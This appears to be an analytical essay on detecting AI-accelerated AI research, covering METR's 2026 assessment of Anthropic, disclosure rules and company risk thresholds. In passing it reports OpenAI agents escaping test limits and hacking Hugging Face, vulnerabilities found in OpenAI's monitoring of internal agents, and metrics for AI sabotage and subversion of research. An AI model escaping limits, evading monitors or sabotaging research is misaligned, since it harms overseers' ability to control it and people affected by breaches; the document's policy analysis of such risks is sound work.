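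Code output is a poor guide to how much AI has sped up research. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output in the second quarter of 2026. In July METR (2026) published an analysis of this figure by Thomas Kwa, though others at METR dispute his assumptions. Kwa found that coding might have become much faster while extra code added little value, or might have sped up less while extra code was worth a lot. If researchers can't easily replace other work with code, coding would have to be at least 23 times as fast to explain the rise.

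A commenter on Kwa's analysis described an extreme case in which researchers used to spend half their time coding and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work, but they would get only twice as much done and need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code is of little use.

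### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking research automation and people's ability to supervise it.

| Metric | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do parts of the work |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results |
| Staged sabotage by AI | How often the company's checks catch it |
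| Tests for deception, cheating and sabotage | How much supervision AI needs |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | How fast efficiency is improving |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI helps, and whether safety teams gain less |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences choices such as launching a training run |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI |
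| Defects in AI-generated work | Whether human review is keeping up |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for supervision is growing |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the work, and whether AI widens the gaps between them |
| Uses of computing power | Whether more of it goes to running AI inside the company |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether spending is shifting from people to machines |
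| Actions AI may take without approval | How much independence AI has |

Scores on research tasks show only what AI might be able to do, and most existing tests cover software engineering. Records of how researchers spend their time or how a company uses its computing power show what has changed, but the changes can have causes other than AI, such as a new company strategy. Headcount could be especially misleading because, before full automation, AI may make each researcher more valuable, so a company might hire more people until shortly before it needed far fewer.

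Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics in combination. A company that let AI influence more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI's work would have reason to worry, even if neither change was alarming alone. Some combinations would also help estimate r. If efficiency quadrupled in a year while cumulative research effort grew 2.5 times, r would be about 1.5. Estimating r this way requires counting the AI's effort as well as the staff's, and separating the effects of better algorithms from those of better data and larger training runs, which Chan and colleagues say is difficult.

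Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal research data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

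### Milestones that researchers named

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations about how this automation would proceed. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then moves on to machine learning research. Field and colleagues divide the path into three stages:

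- AI tools make researchers faster, but people still direct and check the work.
- AI completes parts of a project by itself while people set the overall direction.
- AI carries out whole research cycles, from an idea to a tested result.

In four interviews, researchers suggested tracking progress by task length, from software tasks of an hour or two to research projects of 40 hours or more. A year later, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours, mostly on software tasks. But in its work at Anthropic in the autumn, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. AI therefore seems to have become able to do long software tasks before the third stage, so this ability may be an early sign of that stage but is poor evidence that it has begun.

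Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about their own tools, but they may be more likely to believe in the project they have joined. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, so the sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously.

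### Believed and measured gains

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can be badly wrong. In a trial by METR (2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

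The programmers therefore thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were actually working at 0.84 times. METR also found that when an AI agent worked alone on some of the same tasks, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review, so most of the time saved in writing the code could be lost in repairing it.

The trial used the tools of early 2025, which are now far out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time needed by 18% for programmers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. By then many programmers were unwilling to work without AI, and some withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. The follow-up therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thought the true gain was larger.

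AI companies have nevertheless used staff surveys as evidence about research automation. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes a reaction to an Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of over three. A commenter did not believe the reported speed-up, citing METR's trial. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions, and METR's own research on how poorly people judge speed-ups from AI.

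Surveys can still show which tasks people give to AI, and repeating the same survey may reveal changes over time. But a company that wants to know whether AI is speeding up its research should also measure its models' progress directly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The work took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

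METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks into a single scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
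| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading. The first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate of 1.9, and the second would be a reason to keep it.

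METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that share applied to the whole increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. But METR thought that other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and Anthropic attributed the large gain from Mythos Preview in spring 2026 to human research.

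That gain could also mean that Anthropic made one large jump and then returned to its normal pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that scores from released models could fit this explanation, but argues that scores from unreleased models rule it out. If he is right, people who track only public releases would have missed evidence that the acceleration was continuing.

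The result could apply only to tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and its earlier progress may have been unusually slow. I think the evidence is good enough to take an acceleration seriously, but I would put less weight on the exact figure of two.

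### What a doubled pace would imply

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She reasons that models improve through both better software and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only software progress sped up, software progress would have to triple to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

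Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Under the square-root model, making software progress two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. She means that each researcher would do ten days of work in one day, which is more useful than ten times as many researchers.

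Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra says fits her estimate surprisingly well. This is weak evidence for her estimate, because programmers in METR's trial badly overestimated their own speed. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, the true figure would be about eight times, but nobody knows whether different people using much better tools would make a similar error.

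The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the pace rose only 1.4 times and AI caused 80% of the increase, the same method gives a labour speed-up of about 2.7 times, before allowing for harder discoveries. On the higher estimate, however, a strict bottleneck covering half of research looks unlikely, because it would prevent software progress from ever tripling in speed.

One year of faster progress can't show whether the acceleration will compound. The models of 2027 will be better evidence, as they will be for OpenAI's pretraining loss. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make important contributions by itself.

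Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help others estimate r. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

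METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this account gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

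## Who can see the signs

A few companies hold the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and they decide who reads it. METR, for example, could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's report only because Anthropic let it read the private one. Sarma and colleagues think that the companies are best placed to track research automation and that outsiders working from indirect signs would track it far less reliably.

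### Models in use before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff can use a model to help build its successor as soon as they have access to it, so AI development can start to accelerate before the public has seen the model responsible. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that companies should therefore disclose how they manage risks from internal use, even for models they never release.

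Companies seldom publish the date when staff first used a model, so the gap between internal use and release is hard to measure. For GPT-4, OpenAI published enough to set an upper limit of about seven months. It finished training the model in August 2022, used it internally for programming and customer support, and released it in March 2023. If the best internal model today were seven months ahead of the best public one, and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, its horizon would be almost four times as long.

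Competition encourages companies to release models sooner, but safety concerns can delay a release. A question to ministers in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), tabled on 30 November, refers to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. During such a pause, outsiders cannot use the model, but staff may still be able to.

A change in the gap before release also distorts the trend that outsiders see. Suppose a company has doubled its internal pace, but over the next year the gap grows from two months to six. In those 12 months the public sees only eight months of internal progress, which equals 16 months at the old pace, so the pace seems to have risen by a third. If another company's internal pace stays the same but its gap shrinks from six months to two, the public also sees 16 months of progress in 12. An outsider who saw only the released models couldn't distinguish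 the two companies.

The delay also uses up lead time. In the earlier example, the first clear sign came 26 weeks before AGI. If that sign were a model's performance inside the company, and the company released the model 17 weeks later, outsiders would have 9 weeks left, less than the 11 weeks METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic.

### What companies and evaluators publish

The fastest public source is usually the system card, a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. The card comes out on about the day of the model's release, but the developer chooses what goes into it. wunan quotes a complaint about an Anthropic system card which reported that all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The critic thought the card offered very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. Readers can learn from a card like this that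 the old tests have stopped working, but not what has happened since.

In risk reports, companies argue that their models are safe enough. These reports can cover internal use as well as released products. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR published a review in May that agreed with this conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR found the evidence in the report itself inadequate, and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that models could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. It also asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

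Some of those indicators already existed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists results from internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research among the non-public material that Anthropic shared for the review. These more relevant results went to one reviewer, while the public received a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

Invited evaluators like METR can see much more than the public, on terms they agree with the company. For the assessment of Anthropic, METR let the company redact any non-public information but kept the right to tell readers that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could check what had been removed.

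These arrangements depend on the company's goodwill, and METR acknowledged that its 2025 methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. Evaluators also lack capacity. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a METR statement that outside organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI and struggle to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should help, but evaluators take time to gain experience.

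### Government institutes

Governments can get evidence before the public does if their own staff test models. Asked about Anthropic, the British government said that its AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the institute. A British minister who relied on these tests for warning would have had a gap in the evidence about one of the leading companies.

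The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to new models before and after release. Testing before release usually happens after the developer's staff have begun using the model. It also measures only what the model can do, and a government needs to know more than that about research automation. In March 2025 METR proposed that the American government directly measure how far the leading developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. That would require access to company records as well as models.

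### Employees, investors and legislators

An employee can reveal within a day something that no official report covers. But employees who speak out risk their careers and sometimes their money. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that departing staff could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. One employee may also see only part of the evidence, or misread it. Whistleblowers are therefore better at telling an investigator where to look than at estimating how fast research is going.

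Securities filings have a different strength, because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This is about as direct as a public warning from a company has been, and it came five days after METR called an earlier crossing plausible. Yet the public got it because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A company that stays private may file nothing similar, and one that has gone public normally reports each quarter. A company seeking investors also gains from sounding as if its technology is advancing quickly, although its lawyers will want it to be careful.

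Companies can resist when legislators demand documents. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

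A Commons committee can go further and formally order a company to produce documents, but the House last fined anyone in 1666. Congress can issue a subpoena, a legal order with stronger penalties, though a company can contest it in court for months. Legislators also have to know what is worth requesting. Byrne knew what to ask for because METR had identified the gaps in a published assessment.

### What the law requires

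California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. This reporting duty is the most relevant one for early warning, though it gets less attention than the law's rules on incidents. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public would learn of a warning only if the state passed it on.

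| Measure | What companies must do | Who receives the information | Would it reveal research automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, summarise assessments of risk from internal use | The public for the framework, the state for the rest | Possibly, through the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | Mainly incidents after they happen |
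| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Depends on the duty | Possibly, but an annual audit is slow |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Report on a model's risks by its release, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | Possibly, at release |
| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an internal team and an external audit | A committee of the company's board | Possibly to the board, with no duty to tell anyone else |

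Whether the Californian summaries would reveal an acceleration depends on what the company counts as a catastrophic risk. The law defines the term by outcomes such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A company that doubled the speed of its research could conclude that none of these had become more likely, and would then have little reason to mention the doubling. The same definition limits the law's whistleblower protection, which covers staff who work on these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger. An employee who knew only that research was going much faster might not qualify.

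New York's shorter deadline speeds up incident reports, but AI research could be automated rapidly without causing any incident. Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal AI agents, and METR says they found several new vulnerabilities. News of a known incident can also take months to reach the government concerned, as it did after the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

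Illinois's audits would give outsiders a right to inspect large developers regularly without an invitation. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law as the first by a state to require annual independent audits of these developers. But if AI progress continues at close to its present rate, a model could enter use and become obsolete between two audits.

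The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can use the code of practice to comply. The code lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk to consider. Under the code, companies also estimate when a model will reach their next risk level, and these estimates are closer to a warning than anything in an incident report. But signing the code is voluntary, and the main report on a model is due when the company puts the model on the European market, so a company could postpone the report by keeping its best model for its own researchers.

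Britain has no equivalent law. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked the minister for AI what incident reporting requirements existed. She wrote after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data.

### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding.

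The companies have since agreed to deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date.

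The auditors have no deadline. An auditor who started on 31 December and took as long as METR did at Anthropic would finish in mid-March, more than six weeks after the board committee's first meeting. The accord covers monitoring a model's capabilities during training, so an auditor could come across signs of research automation early. But the risks the accord names are cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems, not research automation. A board that learned of a rapid acceleration could keep it secret without breaking the accord.

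### The case for secrecy

White gives two reasons for withholding METR's evidence from Parliament: it is commercially very sensitive, and it could accelerate other developers. The second reason concerns safety as well as profit, because if Anthropic had found a way to automate part of its research, publishing it could help every rival do the same and leave governments even less time to prepare. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

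Security is another reason, since each organisation that holds secrets is one more target for thieves. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its infrastructure systematically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company may reasonably ask whether a small evaluator or a parliamentary committee can protect the company's research as well as the company can.

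These arguments apply much more to methods than to rates. A rival learns little about how to speed up its research from a figure such as 1.9 times, though it may learn that the effort is worth making. In his reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepts that there is a case against publishing sensitive material, but says that it doesn't rule out confidential disclosure to a committee. He also sees the company's reasoning as a sign that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

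Anthropic's own proposals make its position harder to defend. According to White, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. To enforce such a limit, a government would need measurements of how fast a company's research was progressing, and the unredacted assessment is the best existing example of them.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how computing power is used, and computing's share of research spending. For the most sensitive figures, they would limit access to auditors or a few government officials. In the meantime, outsiders can use public sources to estimate headcount and how computing power is used.

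Reporting only industry totals keeps each company's figures private, but it can hide a sharp change at one company. Suppose six equally large companies each use 10% of their computing power to run AI researchers, and one of them raises its share to 40%. The industry's share rises only to 15%, which could easily be mistaken for gradual growth at every company. The official who compiles the total would see the jump, so the system works as a warning only if that official has the authority to raise an alarm. Totals also give less privacy when few companies report, because each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum for the rest.

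An auditor who reads the raw figures avoids this problem and can publish a conclusion without releasing them. The public then has to trust the auditor, as it already does with METR's assessment. The main improvement would be to give such an auditor access that a company couldn't withdraw. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies start by agreeing on standard measurements, since a company that discloses alone may fear helping its competitors or attracting regulators. Standard measurements would also let an auditor tell whether an acceleration at one company was also happening at others.

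### Chinese developers

Outsiders can see less of how Chinese companies use AI internally, but sometimes more of the models they release. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as its partners in pilot risk assessments, none of them Chinese, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop and use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Even the Chinese government may therefore get no routine reports on internal deployment under those rules, though it has other ways to get information from companies.

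On the other hand, many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can test these models for as long as they like, without the developer's permission. The American institute did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But published weights don't show how much of the developer's research was done by AI, or how much better its next model already is. People abroad would probably notice an acceleration at a Chinese company only through its releases, and if the company stopped publishing weights, foreign evaluators would learn much less from those releases.

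## Why a warning may not lead to action

People can see a sign of danger clearly and still not act. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this would happen with AGI, because no event short of AGI itself would make people feel free to act. AI companies have since set thresholds to serve as alarms. In 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, and Anthropic said it had met one of its own. These cases provide some evidence of how companies respond to their own alarms.

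### The argument that AGI has no fire alarm

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a small room, let smoke in through a vent, and waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

| People in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students reported the smoke |
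| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students reported it |
| Three students | Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups |

If each of the three students had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody reported it in 38%, although the smoke became thick enough to make the students cough.

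Yudkowsky thinks the students were more worried about looking foolish than about a fire. Each tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so each saw two calm people. A fire bell removes the embarrassment by creating common knowledge, meaning everyone knows about the alarm and knows that the others know. People then leave, even though most bells are false alarms.

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nothing can do for AGI what a fire alarm does for a fire, which is to make it socially acceptable to react. This is partly because experts often can't tell how close they are to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the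 first one. Most experts know less than the leading team, so they are even less likely to see success coming. An expert who says "fifty years" may only mean that they can't see how to do it, and that could still be true two years before someone succeeds.

To show how little thought went into confident forecasts, Yudkowsky describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models reached about 90% in 2019.

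Achievements don't settle the question either, because a sceptic can always reply, as many did about chess, that the task needed less intelligence than it seemed. Yudkowsky also collected what prominent researchers said it would take to convince them that AGI was near. They would have to know how to build it with existing tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or feel that a machine was intelligent in conversation. He expected these conditions to be met only when AGI was very close or already here.

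He concluded that people should start preparing now instead of waiting for a clearer sign. He argued that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would wait until year twenty-nine to think about it.

### Replies, and events since 2017

Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She calls a group "groupstruck" when its members hold one another back, and thinks an alarm is only one of several ways to get such a group to act. People have dealt with many dangers that had no alarm, by studying the evidence and discussing it until concern became respectable. She also doubts that fire bells work mainly through common knowledge, since a bell gives people an excuse to leave.

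Governments have sometimes acted on a threat without a single event that convinced everybody it was time. In 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, while scientists were still establishing why a hole had opened over Antarctica. But substitutes for the chemicals were within reach, which made agreement much easier than it would be for AI.

When Latané and Darley interviewed the students who had not reported the smoke in their experiment, the students said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested a "truth gas". Some may have been hiding their embarrassment, but others may have taken their companions' calm as evidence that they were safe. The difference matters for AGI because embarrassed people need a signal that makes it acceptable to act, whereas people wrongly reassured by others need better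 information, which an evaluator such as METR can provide.

Yudkowsky's examples of inventors are weaker evidence than they look, because he chose people who were too pessimistic shortly before a success. Others were too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The leaders of today's AI companies have also tended to promise results slightly earlier than they arrived. Insiders now give some of the earliest dates for AGI, and outsiders have to decide how much to discount those dates.

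Since 2017 it has become much easier to talk about the danger without embarrassment. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the following May hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A television station in Tallahassee carried Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) on the day METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Yudkowsky had predicted that people would not be able to discuss imminent AGI without fear of looking foolish until very shortly before it came, so either he was wrong or AGI is now very close.

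His other prediction has held up better, since no event has made people agree that AGI is imminent. But embarrassment no longer seems to be the main obstacle. A student who walks out of a smoky room alone loses very little, while a company that stops its research alone may lose its market to a rival. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Common knowledge of the danger doesn't solve this problem, because every company can know about the danger, know that its rivals know, and still want them to stop first.

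### What companies promise to do at a threshold

A threshold could partly serve as a fire alarm. If a company names a level of ability or risk in advance and says what it will do on reaching it, a staff member who later reports that the threshold has been crossed is applying a rule and doesn't have to worry about seeming alarmist.

OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate a model's cybersecurity risk as High or Critical (SiliconANGLE). Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes that policy's threshold for automated research in detail. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds for all leading developers, drawn up after a workshop with 20 participants from companies, universities, civil society and policymaking.

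| Threshold | When a developer reaches it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber risk | A model can attack well-defended systems by itself, without instructions on how to do it | In the 2025 edition, halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | A model could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI helps to double the pace of progress | Record critical development work, step up security research, test models systematically for misalignment, report on progress |
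| Clymer and colleagues, first threshold | Giving up AI agents would cost more productivity than laying off half the researchers and engineers | Understand how its systems are trained and tested, and detect agents that misuse computing power |
| Clymer and colleagues, second threshold | AI could rapidly reach catastrophic abilities with little computing power and little human help | Tell its government about new catastrophic risks, and protect its software from well-funded thieves |

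Clymer and colleagues suggest definitions for the terms in their second threshold. "Rapidly" could mean within a year, "little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and "catastrophic" includes the ability to kill tens of millions of people. They accept that AI may never cross this threshold.

Anthropic may already have crossed the first threshold, at which a company would lose more output by giving up AI than by laying off half its researchers. If AI makes each researcher u times as productive, a company that gave it up would keep 1/u of its output, while one that laid off half its researchers would keep about half, so the threshold is crossed when u passes 2. Cotra estimated that u was about ten at Anthropic, and more cautious assumptions gave 2.7. Both figures depend on METR's uncertain estimate of the overall pace, but if either is close,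 Anthropic crossed the threshold without anyone announcing it.

Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They meant the thresholds as deadlines for preparation, and warn that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. A developer that began when the paper came out in 2025 would still be preparing most of them at the end of 2026.

### OpenAI and the critical cyber threshold

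OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High for cybersecurity risk. In early August 2026, its tests of the unreleased Astra showed large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The tests had taken place over the previous few days, so OpenAI detected the problem, assessed it and told the public in about a week.

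*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was pausing work and slowing Astra down. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing new monitoring that required about 20% extra computing power. If that requirement applied to all of OpenAI's computing, and its computing power grew fourfold a year, the monitoring would set it back by about seven weeks of growth (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.13 years). That delay would be substantial in a close race, but not enough to take a company out of it.

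By then OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and it released Astra in September, within eight weeks of the first announcement. News reports said that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team. Moving the team's work elsewhere in the company could be harmless, but someone still needs to be responsible for noticing when a model has reached a threshold and have the authority to delay a release.

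There may have been good reasons to rewrite the rules. A company learns a lot from the first model that comes near a threshold, and the old rules may have fitted the case badly. OpenAI had also found only that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. A company that acts on this standard gets an earlier warning but also more false alarms. This is especially true as its tests become saturated, because a test that every new model passes can't rule anything out.

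When a company changes its rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is improving them or relaxing them because they have become inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects the leading companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model seems obviously dangerous, even if it has not technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, the companies are relying on their own judgement of the danger, and a published threshold is of little help to outsiders in predicting what they will do.

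### Anthropic and the research threshold

Anthropic's threshold was harder to apply because it concerns the pace of research, which no single test can measure. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling of that pace, so that one year brings progress that would previously have taken two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to speed up even more if the trend continues.

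The decision took most of the second half of 2026:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Anthropic has the models that METR later reviews |
| August | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up its research by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | It warns investors that it may not notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
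| 5 November | METR publishes its review |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2, which it does not consider to have met the threshold |
| 10 November | It tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

Anthropic had said in August that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* says that in the private version of the report, the company thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low.

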